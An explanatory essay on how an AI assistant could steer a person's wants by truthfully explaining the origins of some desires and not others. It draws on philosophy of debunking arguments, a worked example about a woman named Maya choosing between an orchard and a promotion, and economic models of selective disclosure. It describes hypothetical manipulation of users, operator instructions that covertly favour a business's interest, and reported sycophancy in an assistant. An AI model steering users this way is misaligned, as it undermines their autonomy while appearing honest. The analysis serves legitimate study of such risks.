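# Selective Debunking of Desires by AI: How True Stories About Where a Want Came From Can Steer a Person

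## What does it mean to debunk a desire, and how could that steer someone?

Selective debunking of desires means influencing what people want by truthfully telling them where some of their wants came from but not others. Someone who learns that a long-held wish began in childhood guilt may come to trust that wish less. If an AI assistant explains the origins of a wish only when it, or the company behind it, would prefer the person not to have that wish, the person may drift toward the wants it left unexplained, even though everything it said was accurate. The topic connects an old philosophical dispute about whether the causes of a desire can count against it with more recent work on AI systems that advise people about their lives.

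A desire, as the term is used here, is something a person wants for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls such desires intrinsic and contrasts them with instrumental ones, for things a person wants only as a means to something else. A desire still counts as intrinsic if the person wants the thing both for its own sake and as a means. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

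An origin story is an account of what caused a person's desire, such as an upbringing, an advertisement, a rivalry or biology. An origin disclosure occurs when an AI tells a person an origin story about one of their own desires. Debunking a desire means presenting its origin story in a way that lowers the person's confidence in the desire. A vindicating story raises or preserves that confidence, for example by tracing the desire to the person's good experiences with what they want.

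Whether a story about a desire's origin debunks or vindicates the desire depends on more than the story's content. The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires by exposing them to facts, and he thought certain origins suspect. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, lists them: false beliefs, misleading advertising or cultural bias, generalizing from an untypical case (such as fearing all dogs after one bite), and severe early deprivation, as when childhood poverty produces a drive to get rich. Piper doubts that thinking about the poverty would make that drive fade. A rich man who remembers being poor may congratulate himself on how far he has come and want the money more. So the same true sentence, "you want this because you grew up poor", can weaken the desire in one person and strengthen it in another,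 and the speaker's phrasing presumably affects which happens.

An assistant debunks selectively when it debunks some desires and spares others because of what the desires are for, not how they arose. A disfavored desire is one that the AI, its developer or an operator (a business that builds a product on the developer's model and can give the model instructions) would prefer the person not to have. Unequal treatment alone doesn't make debunking selective. An assistant that questions a craving that began with last week's advertisement, but not a love of swimming that grew over twenty years, may be responding to their different histories. The problem arises when two desires have equally doubtful histories, the evidence for both histories is equally good, and the assistant tells the person about only one.

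### Correcting a means, changing an end

Most factual help concerns the means to something a person already wants. A woman going out to buy bread is told that the shop is closed, so she goes to another one, still wanting bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an instrumental desire comes from reasoning that one thing would help bring about another, which the person already wants. If the person stops believing that the first thing would help, they lose their instrumental desire for it but still want the second.

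Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a similar example. The page describes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI should do what people would want it to do if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. In the example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade, because your friend would ask for that if he could see inside. In another case on the page, which works differently, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they are acting out of goodness of heart. If they saw a printout of all their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. They would give up on the ban because of what they learned about themselves, without learning anything new about shoes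 or the law.

In a talk that Massimo Pigliucci reported on Science 2.0 in 2013, the philosopher Adam Elga argued that a suspicious source is never in itself a reason to reconsider a preference. He distinguished a preference's source, meaning its cause, from its grounds, meaning the reasons in its favor. Learning the source helps only in certain circumstances. It may be evidence against a claim on which the preference depends. For example, if an assassin has implanted in you a liking for the glass of water on your desk, the water is probably poisoned. It may also show that the preference departs from what you really prefer, as when an eye-catching picture on the cup leads a lover of caffeine to order decaf. Or it may reveal a conflict with something you care about more. In Elga's example, a jealous acquaintance who hopes you will look silly talks you into a flashy outfit, and you like flashy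 outfits but hate embarrassment more.

Elga thought people distrust suspicious sources in general because such sources often do come with one of these problems. An origin story is therefore a reason to check whether the person believes anything false about the wish, or whether it conflicts with something they care about more. Telling someone "that's just nostalgia" and stopping there encourages them to skip that check. Pigliucci adds a case where neither problem seems to be present. A man prefers classical symphonies to atonal music because he heard only the former as a child. Pigliucci sees no reason for him to revisit his taste after learning this.

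Means and ends are harder to tell apart in life than in the examples. Piper discusses a person who wants to be a stockbroker because it would satisfy his parents' wish for his financial security, and who then discovers that they care more about his happiness. This is both a story about where his desire came from and an ordinary correction about means. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe human preferences as layered, with short-term wants, instrumental goals, identities and values that coexist and sometimes conflict. A career choice can involve every layer, and the person making it may not know beforehand which one a new fact will disturb.

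### Why an assistant would discuss origins at all

The simplest reason is that users raise the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a sample of a million conversations with its assistant from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in some 38,000 of these, roughly 6%, people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. Work and careers accounted for 26% of the guidance conversations. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, which Newsday reported in 2026, found that 27% of Americans, and almost 40% of adults under 50, take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, a broad category that includes entertainment. One user, a retired psychologist, records her dreams with AI and sometimes asks for help analyzing them. Another has uploaded a statement of his values and his personality test results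 to create a "personal coach" for big decisions. A respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) talks to AI about worries, including "decisions about my future".

None of these figures counts people who ask a chatbot why they want something. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to analyze a dream could easily ask that too, and advice on whether to take a job will often include discussion of why the job appeals. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected that people would come to use assistants as counsellors, and even consult them when choosing life goals.

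There is also a reason of principle. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human aims or values, have long asked which human wants a system should serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists informed preferences among the candidates, meaning that the AI does what a person would want it to do if that person were rational and informed. This is attractive because people often want things out of ignorance or poor reasoning. They also adapt to bad circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone who has had a life of misfortune and few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation and want less than a luckier person would. This is also an account of where a want came from, and it matters because an assistant that took such a person's modest wishes at face value would help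 to keep her deprived.

So saying nothing about where a desire came from also has drawbacks. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a paper on how generative AI may intervene in the formation of desires, warns that assistants optimized to keep our preferences stable and predictable could make it harder for us to notice that we want something different.

To serve people's informed preferences, somebody has to work out what those preferences are. Gabriel points out that this means applying a "corrective lens" to the preferences people actually show. He adds, following David Hume, that a fully informed person could still have any end, including a harmful one. Hume's point is about logic, though, and leaves open how a given piece of information will affect a given person. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on such effects, since self-knowledge is one of its three directions of improvement. Brandt's test, which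 he called cognitive psychotherapy, relies on them too. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains that the person confronts a desire with relevant information, repeatedly and vividly, and the desire is rational if it survives. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the desire, so he ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods. He also saw, as Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* records, that too broad a version of the test would condemn virtually all learned desires. That raises the question of whether a discrediting story can be told about every desire.

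A more modest approach is to ask people directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned to, considers asking someone what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. It describes this as a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, since the person's existing convictions can distort the answer.

The idealized versions all assume complete information, which an actual conversation lacks. The printout in the green shoes case contains all of the person's emotions, and Brandt's standard is what a desire would be after facts and logic had influenced it as much as possible. A chatbot's reply runs to a few paragraphs, so something has to determine which facts go into it. An assistant could obey all of Brandt's prohibitions, including those on loaded words and rewards, and still leave out half of what matters.

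Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that definitions of idealized preferences usually assume calm reflection with full information and plenty of time. But the wish to be guided by calm reflection is itself a preference, and not everyone has it. Some people feel that their true wants show in the more emotional parts of their lives. To them, learning that a wish is full of feeling is no reason to doubt it.

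### Maya's two wishes

Suppose that Maya grew up on her family's orchard and now works for a company in the city. She wants to go back and run the orchard, but she also wants a promotion that would keep her in the city for years. The promotion comes with a raise, but assume she would want it even without one, so that she wants each option at least partly for its own sake. Over several months she has told her assistant a good deal about her life, including the following, all of which is true.

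| What Maya wants | A true story that may discredit it | A true story that may vindicate it |
|---|---|---|
| To return to the orchard | She feels guilty about having left, and remembers the good harvests better than the bad ones | She spent several summers grafting trees, did it well and loved it |
| To take the promotion | Her interest began when a former classmate, an old rival, got a similar post | She filled in as manager for a year and enjoyed running the team |

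Maya asks the assistant to help her understand what she really wants. It replies, gently and accurately, that she often mentions guilt when she talks about the orchard, and that she mostly remembers its good years. It asks whether the wish might be more about the past than about the life she would have there. Then it helps her plan her first months in the job she would be promoted to, without mentioning the classmate.

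If Maya reacts as many people might, she now sees her wish for the orchard as a leftover feeling and her wish for the promotion as a plain ambition with no history that needs examining, so she leans toward the city.

Now suppose the assistant makes the opposite choice, with the same months of conversation to draw on and the same question from Maya. It remarks that she showed no interest in managing anyone until her old rival became a manager, and asks whether she would still want the job if he had never become one. It discusses only the practical side of the orchard, such as when her apartment lease ends and what new trees would cost, and doesn't mention guilt or nostalgia. Maya leans toward going home.

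Her past and the evidence available to the assistant are the same in both versions. Only the discrediting story she hears is different, and if she responds as the example supposes, that is enough to lead her to a different life. Neither reply contains a factual error, but whether the assistant has manipulated her is a separate question.

Small changes to the example would remove the selectivity. If Maya had never mentioned the classmate, the assistant would have had nothing more to disclose. If she had asked only why she missed the orchard, an answer about the orchard alone would have answered her question. If the assistant had told her about both the guilt and the rivalry, she might have trusted both wishes less or decided that neither story mattered much. Either way, the push in one direction would have been weaker or absent.

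### Where the choice could come from

There are at least three possible reasons the assistant brought up guilt and left out rivalry, and one is the developer's intention. A company might believe that ambition is good for people, or that ties to home hold them back, and train its model accordingly. Developers can change how a model handles a particular kind of personal advice. Anthropic found that Claude was too ready to agree with users who asked about their relationships, so it built synthetic relationship scenarios, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed excessively half as often when giving relationship guidance, although Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data. Anthropic wanted franker advice, and nothing in the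 episode suggests that it disfavored anyone's desires, but a developer that did could presumably use much the same method.

The choice might instead come from an operator's instruction. Suppose Maya's assistant belongs to a recruitment service that earns a fee whenever a candidate accepts a post. The service could tell the model to help users "explore any hesitation about accepting an offer". This sounds considerate and doesn't mention the origins of desires, but it would lead the model to examine the wishes that compete with the job and leave the wish for the job alone. Franklin and colleagues note that companies already design commercial recommender systems to serve the platform's interest by getting people to click, buy or stay longer.

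It is also possible that nobody chose which desires a model debunks. Training can leave a model with habits its makers never wanted, such as the excessive agreement that Anthropic set out to reduce. It appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic made it harder for the model to stay neutral when a user pushed back after giving only one side of a story. Nobody chose that difference between topics, and a leaning about desires could arise in a similar way, though this is conjecture. If the text a model learned from more often describes a move to the city as growth and a return home as retreat, the model might bring up guilt and nostalgia when someone mentions an orchard, but offer no similar explanation when someone wants a promotion.

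An overly agreeable assistant could also debunk desires one-sidedly. If Maya already sounded keen on the city, it might tell her a story that undercuts her desire for the orchard because that suited her mood. In another week, if she leaned towards the orchard, it might undercut her desire for the city instead. The choice of story would then follow her mood, not a preference of the AI or the companies behind it.

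These causes can combine, and they need different remedies. An operator can delete an instruction in a minute, while a leaning from training may go unnoticed until somebody measures it. Maya can't tell the causes apart, because the paragraph about guilt and good harvests could be identical in every case.

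## Can a discrediting story be told about every desire?

Brandt worried that too broad a test would condemn nearly every desire a person has learned. Whether he was right depends on what counts as discrediting a desire. People who raise the question may mean any of three claims. One is that every desire has causes the person did not choose. Another is that every desire has some causal description that is true but unflattering. The strongest is that every desire has an origin that undermines it, giving anyone who knows that origin good reason to want the thing less. People can easily slip from one claim to another because "you only want that because..." can express all three. The claims aren't equally plausible, and an assistant that steers Maya toward the city relies on only one of them.

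### Causes nobody chose

Few desires, if any, can be traced back entirely to a person's own choices. A man can set out to acquire a taste for opera and sit through a dull winter of performances until he enjoys them. But he does this because he already wants something else, perhaps to share his wife's evenings, and that want has causes too. The causes eventually go back to his childhood, before he had chosen anything.

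This doesn't tell us whether the desire is a good one to have. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, makes the same point about beliefs. Every belief has a causal explanation, including the true and well-supported ones, so merely having one can't make a belief unjustified. Sometimes the cause is also the justification. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of his own belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name, and that memory is also good evidence for the belief. Similarly, Maya wants to go back to the orchard because she loved grafting trees during her summers there, and that is also a reason to go.

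Even so, causes often feel as though they count against a want. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this is because people picture their wanting as starting with themselves, so an account of its causes makes the want seem less their own. The better the account predicts the want, the more agency they feel they have lost, and if it makes the want look inevitable, the loss feels complete. His example is hunger. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and someone who knows this may feel slightly puppeteered by it. Byrnes thinks this picture of wanting is scientifically wrong and somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture.

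If Byrnes is right, an origin story undermines a desire to some degree just by naming a cause, whether or not that cause was bad. But then good causes should feel undermining too, and often they don't. A woman who says she got her love of fishing from her grandfather doesn't seem to feel that it is any less hers. Byrnes's partial answer is that people tend to see motives they are happy about as their own and motives they are unhappy about as intrusions. That would make origin stories most unsettling for wants the person already half regrets. His account rests on introspection and how people talk, and he offers no experiment to support it.

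### Unflattering descriptions

Kahane imagines that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent. He uses the example to show that a true fact about a belief's causes can be irrelevant to it, since the theory of relativity would be no less well supported. But the same fact could easily be used to debunk a desire. Someone could have told the young Einstein, "You only want to do physics because you weren't good enough at music." If Kahane's supposition were right, this would be roughly true, but it would leave out everything Einstein had come to like about physics.

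Discrediting stories are easy to find because a desire that matters to someone usually has many causes, and some of them are likely to involve envy, vanity, fear or luck. One cause can also be described in several ways. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, discuss people who accept affirmative action for Black people but not for white people. Skin color sounds like an arbitrary reason for judging the two cases differently, while a history of mistreatment sounds like a relevant one. Similarly, a daughter's wish to live near her mother might come from what one observer calls love and another calls dependence.

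The biological origins of a desire are often embarrassing even when nothing in the person's own history is. Kahane mentions the tension between admiring someone's beauty and knowing that the response evolved to detect fertility, health and freedom from parasites.

"Every desire" is probably still too strong. A man with a toothache wants it to stop, perhaps because animals that minded injury left more offspring, but few people would find that explanation unflattering. The claim is more plausible for desires that people take to an adviser, such as those about where to live or what work to do.

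The story also has to be true, and many origin stories are guesses. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, makes this complaint about evolutionary explanations of morality, which infer a prehistoric cause from the beliefs people have now. Even if a belief helps people survive, he notes, we don't know that they hold it for that reason. Likewise, although our example stipulated that Maya wants a job like her rival's because of the rivalry, an assistant may have evidence of the rivalry and the desire without evidence that one led to the other.

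Here are four ordinary desires, each with a discrediting story and a vindicating one. Both stories about each desire could be true of the same person.

| Desire | A story that may discredit it | A story that may vindicate it |
|---|---|---|
| To have a child | Her close friends all had babies within two years, and she feels left behind | She has looked after her nephew most weekends since he was born, and enjoys it |
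| To play the cello | His father gave up music young and has pushed him toward it ever since | He borrowed a cello for a term and kept practicing after the lessons ended |
| To live by the sea | She spent one sunny week there ten years ago, with no work to do | She lived on the same coast for three winters and walked the beach in all weathers |
| To give away a tenth of his income | He started after a colleague he admires praised someone else for doing it | He worked for a year in a clinic that kept running out of medicine |

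Some discrediting stories are more damaging than others. The sunny week may have led the woman to expect the whole year to feel like a holiday, a mistake she can check for. If she also spent three winters there, she has largely checked already. The father's pushing explains how his son took up the cello but leaves open whether the son will like playing it. The colleague's praise has even less bearing on the donor's wish, because the clinic's patients need medicine whoever prompted him to give.

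The wish for a child is harder to judge. She might not have wanted one if her friends had stayed childless, or if her sister had moved abroad and taken the nephew with her. In both stories her wish depends on circumstances that could have been different, so that dependence can't be what makes one of them discrediting.

### How debunking works on beliefs

To tell whether any such story really undermines a desire, it helps to look at beliefs, for which philosophers have worked out the argument in more detail. In Kahane's version it has two premises and a conclusion:

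- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person believes something.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

Someone who settles a question by flipping a coin has an unjustified belief, because how the coin lands doesn't depend on the answer, though the belief may still be true. Shafer-Landau's example is a man who says that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish. You don't know how many there are, but you learn that he took the figure from the U.S. trade deficit for 2011. You can dismiss his belief without counting any fish, although he could be right by luck.

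Both premises are hard to satisfy. Kahane illustrates this with a speculation about Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease led to his views on alienation, it might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or set him looking for good arguments that then sustained the belief. The causal premise holds only if the off-track process leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. Rejecting a view because of where it came from, without showing this, is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

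In 1941 C. S. Lewis described a related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. Lewis called it Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his mother answer his father's claim about triangles with "Oh you say that because you are a man," and concludes that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis found examples in Freudianism and Marxism. FEE, an American free-market foundation, recounts one in which a Freudian says that people who think Elizabeth I was a great queen have a mother complex.

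Lewis advised that if a man says he has a large bank balance, we should check his sums first and ask about wishful thinking only if they are wrong. This is good advice when a claim can be checked. But Kahane points out that reasons eventually run out, especially on questions of value, and people then fall back on intuition. If someone debunks the intuition, the belief may have nothing left to support it.

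A person can quickly run out of reasons for wanting something for its own sake. Maya can check whether the orchard makes money, but she can't calculate whether to love orchard life. This lack of reasons would make the origins of desires matter more than the origins of beliefs only if there is something a desire can fail to track, as a belief can fail to track the truth.

### What could a desire fail to track?

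Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking of values presupposes objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude toward them. If people's deepest concerns are the source of value, there is no independent truth for those concerns to match or fail to match. An objectivist can therefore ask whether the process behind Maya's wish tends to produce wishes for good things, but anyone who rejects objectivism needs another standard.

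Kumar and May are less worried about this. They say that any plausible theory of morality leaves room for error, even one on which moral truth depends on people's responses. There seems to be similar room for error in desires, since people who have never heard of objectivism say, often after getting what they wanted, that they wanted the wrong thing.

One possible standard, then, is whether the person would find the thing satisfying. On this view, a good origin is one that would have led to a different desire if the thing had been disappointing. Three winters on a cold coast qualify, since they would have put off most people who disliked it, but one sunny week does not. Kahane describes a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. A woman who would want any job her rival had just got is in much the same position. But people also want some things that have nothing to do with their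 own satisfaction. A father may want his children to do well after his death, when he won't be there to be pleased or disappointed.

Another possible standard is whether a desire fits with the other things a person cares about, and Elga's flashy outfit failed it. This standard doesn't require objectivism. However, the other cares have origins too, so somebody has to decide which desires to judge the rest by. If Maya's guilt conflicts with her ambition, she can't tell from the conflict alone which one to distrust.

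Neither standard supports the claim that every desire has an undermining origin, because some desires grew out of long and honest experience of the thing desired and fit well with the rest of the person's life. Someone who says that these desires are undermined too would need a further standard that the desires fail, and a reason to accept that standard.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction* also helps show a difference between beliefs and desires. Cohen grew up in a communist home in Montreal and kept his egalitarian views, but it bothered him that he might have had milder ones if he had grown up in a richer part of the city. He imagines identical twins separated at birth, one of whom becomes a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. When they meet, each realizes that if they had been swapped, she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith.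 Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep believing as they do. His principle is that you have good reason to believe one thing over a rival only if you can justifiably think your grounds are better than those of the people who believe the rival.

Cohen found the problem in drier subjects too. He accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on more than that. He had studied at Oxford, where philosophers relied on the distinction, while most of his contemporaries at Harvard rejected it. He had worked hard at the arguments, but he suspected that he would have found those against the distinction more impressive if he had gone to Harvard. The principle seemed undeniable to him, but he wasn't sure that the argument he built on it was sound, and he found it hard to accept its conclusion that many inherited beliefs are irrational.

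The twins could instead differ in their desires. One grew up on the coast and wants to live by the sea, and the other grew up in the hills and wants to live there. They can agree that if they had been swapped at birth, each would have the other's wish. Neither has to give up the wish, because the two wishes don't contradict each other as the two creeds do. Cohen says that the influence of the past is less unsettling for feelings than for beliefs. The political theorist Brian Barry put an in-between case to him, in which two people see the same play and disagree about how good it is. Cohen replied that if they attribute the difference entirely to their backgrounds, it is peculiar for them to go on disagreeing. It wouldn't be peculiar for one of them to go on enjoying the play more.

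### Does debunking spread?

The best-known attempts to debunk some values and spare others come from the philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but many accept diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Greene suggests that evolution gave people a strong aversion to close-quarters violence, which has a long history, but not to newer, indirect ways of killing. Singer says the difference between these ways of killing has no moral importance. Both conclude that intuitions against using people as a means deserve less trust, and that this favors utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being.

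Utilitarians such as Greene exempt utilitarian intuitions from debunking because they think those intuitions have better origins. That would be a fair reason if it were true, but Kahane doubts it. Greene is uncomfortable saying that we may ignore distant children because evolution happened to leave us unmoved by them. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about children nearby, so an egoist could equally say that we should help nobody. Self-interest has an obvious evolutionary explanation too, as do the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad, on which many versions of utilitarianism depend.

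Singer holds that impartial concern for everyone comes from reason, which extends a narrower concern that evolution gave us. Kahane compares this to telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his own yard that he ought to count all the grass in the world. Counting the rest is pointless if counting the grass in his yard was. Singer also says that the intuition that it is bad for a person to be killed doesn't seem to come from our evolutionary past. Shafer-Landau also objects, because an aversion to death is about as useful for survival as anything could be.

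Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will overturn a great many of our values, so nobody can use it against only an opponent's values. Kumar and May disagree. They think that narrow debunking arguments can succeed but sweeping ones fail, because an influence on moral beliefs is rarely both strong and clearly distorting. They call this the debunker's dilemma.

They take the order and wording of questions as an example of the weak kind. These obviously shouldn't matter, but a meta-analysis found that about 80% of the moral intuitions in studies of such effects stayed the same, even leaving out the studies that found no effect. Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, is another example. A meta-analysis found that it made moral judgments only slightly harsher, with no significant effect after correction for publication bias. Evolution, on the other hand,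 has had a large influence, but the concerns it produced include fairness, harm and reciprocity, which are hardly off track if anything like the Golden Rule is part of morality.

Kumar and May recommend comparing two similar cases that people judge differently and finding out what explains the difference. They cite a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and almost none just before one, though they caution that one study isn't enough. If the finding holds up, similar applicants got different answers because of hunger, which is irrelevant. The argument shows only that the judges should treat like cases alike. It doesn't show that the hungry judges were too harsh, because the judges who had eaten may have been too lenient.

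The method carries over to desires fairly well. Suppose a man was equally happy to visit Lisbon or Porto but now strongly prefers Lisbon, and he learns that the whole difference comes from a poster in his stairwell. This gives him less reason to pay extra for Lisbon, but no reason to stay at home. Because the method applies only to the difference between two desires, it can correct one preference without casting doubt on everything else the man wants.

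### Stories that vindicate

Some stories about where a value came from give a person more reason to trust it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Kahane quotes, thought that people should be more confident in beliefs they form naturally, before anyone has taught them. That makes sense if a good and all-knowing God designed human minds, but it makes much less sense if natural selection did. So a vindicating story, like a discrediting one, depends on premises that may be false.

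Kumar and May give a more everyday example, in which a parent punishes a child whenever the child makes her angry. This sounds like a poor way for the child to learn about right and wrong, until we learn that lying, cheating, stealing and hitting people are what regularly make this parent angry. The first description is still accurate after this fact is added, but it is much less discrediting.

Bernard Williams offered a vindicating history of truthfulness, which people value for its own sake. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information, since each can see things that the others can't. They need people who take care to get things right and who say what they believe. People who told the truth only when it benefited them would not be reliable enough, so the community does better if its members value truthfulness in itself.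 A person can accept this account and care about truth no less. Matthieu Queloz, in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), defends this way of explaining ideas by the needs they meet, and argues that it can also help us see when an idea should change.

Williams's case matters here because it concerns something people value as an end. His story traces this value to its usefulness but shows that it is useful only if people value it in itself, so the explanation need not demote it. This helps a particular person only up to a point, because a value can serve a community and still be bad for someone who holds it, as loyalty sometimes is. It is also easy to make up a story in which almost any desire meets some need, so an assistant could make the desires it favors look good as readily as it debunks the others.

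### What selective debunking needs

In the first version of Maya's conversation, the assistant told her a true and unflattering story about the guilt behind her wish for the orchard. She leaned toward the city because she heard nothing about the rivalry behind her wish for the promotion. This would happen even if neither origin gave her a good reason to change her mind. It would also happen if both origins were equally undermining, although she would then have as much reason to doubt the promotion as the orchard.

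Even if every desire had an undermining origin, that wouldn't justify what the assistant did, because the same would apply to the promotion. Kahane points out that debunking explanations may be available for both sides of a dispute, and that undermining one belief doesn't establish its opposite. At most it makes the opposite more credible by comparison, and that advantage disappears if the opposite has an equally bad history.

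The claim that desires have unchosen causes isn't enough for steering either, because it applies equally to every desire and often isn't discrediting. "You want the orchard because of things that happened to you" probably wouldn't weaken Maya's desire. The assistant needs something specific and a little embarrassing to say about whichever desire is disfavored. It doesn't need to be able to do this for every desire. It may have nothing discrediting to say about wanting a toothache to stop, but after several months of conversation it will probably have something discrediting to say about any career Maya is considering.

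## How can true statements, selectively chosen, change what someone wants?

Economists have long studied people in roughly the assistant's position, who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. The usual example is a seller who knows the flaws in his goods. The best-known result about such sellers implies that withholding facts shouldn't work. If Maya reasoned like the buyers in these models, she would take the assistant's silence about her wish for the promotion as a sign that it knew something unflattering about that wish too.

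### Why silence should give a seller away

Milgrom (1981) argued in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to his product. Once buyers think this way, the salesman has to reveal nearly everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose a grower is selling a crop of apples to a wholesaler who can't examine it. An inspector has given the crop a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the grower has the certificate. He can show it or leave it in a drawer, but he can't forge it. The wholesaler pays $1,000 for each grade she expects the crop to have. The reasoning then goes as follows:

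1. If the wholesaler takes silence to mean an average crop, she pays a silent grower $3,000. Growers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing the certificate.
2. Silence now comes only from growers with a 1, 2 or 3, whose crops are worth $2,000 on average. A grower with a 3 therefore shows his certificate too.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, worth $1,500 on average, so a grower with a 2 shows his.
4. Only growers with a 1 stay silent, and the wholesaler knows exactly what their silence means.

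Economists call this unraveling. No law forces the growers to disclose anything, because the wholesaler's suspicion is enough.

Maya could protect herself in the same way if she knew that the assistant wanted her to take the promotion and knew what material it had. She would assume that any fact it left out was either a good one about the orchard or a bad one about the promotion. The assistant would then gain nothing by leaving facts out.

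### What the wholesaler knows and Maya doesn't

The wholesaler knows that a certificate exists, but in the model in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), investors don't know whether a company's manager has any information to release. Dye wanted to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn.

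Suppose that half the growers never had an inspection and can't prove it, so a silent grower may simply have no certificate to show. Out of every ten growers, five have no certificate, and their crops average grade 3. One has a 1, one has a 2, and the other three have better grades. If the growers with a 1 and a 2 stay silent along with the five, the seven silent growers' crops average about grade 2.6, and the wholesaler pays about $2,570 for each. The grower with a 2 would get less by showing his certificate, so he doesn't show it. A grower with a 3 still shows his. The unraveling stops partway, and the crops graded 1 and 2 sell for more than they are worth.

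Maya is in a weaker position than this wholesaler. After months of conversation, she doesn't remember everything she told the assistant, and she can't see what it inferred. If it doesn't mention the classmate, it may never have connected him with the promotion.

The wholesaler also knows that growers want a high price, but Maya doesn't know whether her assistant favors the city, the orchard or neither. If she wrongly thinks it wants her to go home, she will hear its remark about guilt as a reluctant admission and give it more weight than if it came from a neutral party.

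An assistant that picks facts to suit a particular listener can help her. If it knew Maya had never thought about winters on the orchard, it would do her a favor by bringing them up. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners who use personal information about their audience to choose what to reveal, and shows how both the senders and their audience can benefit. The results depend partly on how much the senders compete and whether the audience is wary of their collecting such information.

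Finally, the wholesaler is waiting to hear only one thing, the grade, so she notices that the grower hasn't mentioned it. Maya, however, asked an open question and received a thoughtful answer, and nothing in it draws her attention to what is missing.

### Four unflattering facts

How much selection matters depends on how many facts the assistant can choose from. Suppose Maya is initially 70% sure that she would endorse her wish for the orchard on reflection. Suppose also that each fact about where a desire came from has a 40% chance of being unflattering if she would endorse the desire, and a 60% chance if she wouldn't, independently of the other facts. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

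The assistant tells her four facts, all unflattering. If she assumes they weren't selected, each one is two-thirds as likely for a desire she would endorse as for one she wouldn't (0.4 divided by 0.6). Her odds of endorsing the desire start at 7 to 3. Multiplying 7/3 by two-thirds four times gives about 0.46, which is a probability of about 32%, so she goes from being fairly confident in the wish to thinking she would probably disown it.

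Now suppose she knows that the assistant had ten facts and would show her four unflattering ones whenever it could. Then she has learned only that at least four of the ten were unflattering. That happens about 62% of the time for desires she would endorse and 95% of the time for desires she wouldn't. The ratio is about 0.65, so the odds that she would endorse this desire fall only to about 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

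| Facts the assistant had | Chance that at least four are unflattering, if she would endorse the desire | The same chance, if she wouldn't | Her confidence after hearing four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| 6 | 18% | 54% | 43% |
| 10 | 62% | 95% | 60% |
| 20 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 70% |

With twenty facts to choose from, the assistant could almost always find four unflattering ones, whatever the desire was like, so hearing them should not change Maya's view of it. Selected facts should count for less when the pool is larger, and months of conversation about someone's life would probably supply far more than twenty.

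The omitted facts can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose that exactly four of the ten facts were unflattering. Hearing only those four lowered Maya's confidence to 32%, but hearing all ten should raise it above where it started, to 84%, because four unflattering facts in ten is what she would expect of a desire she would endorse.

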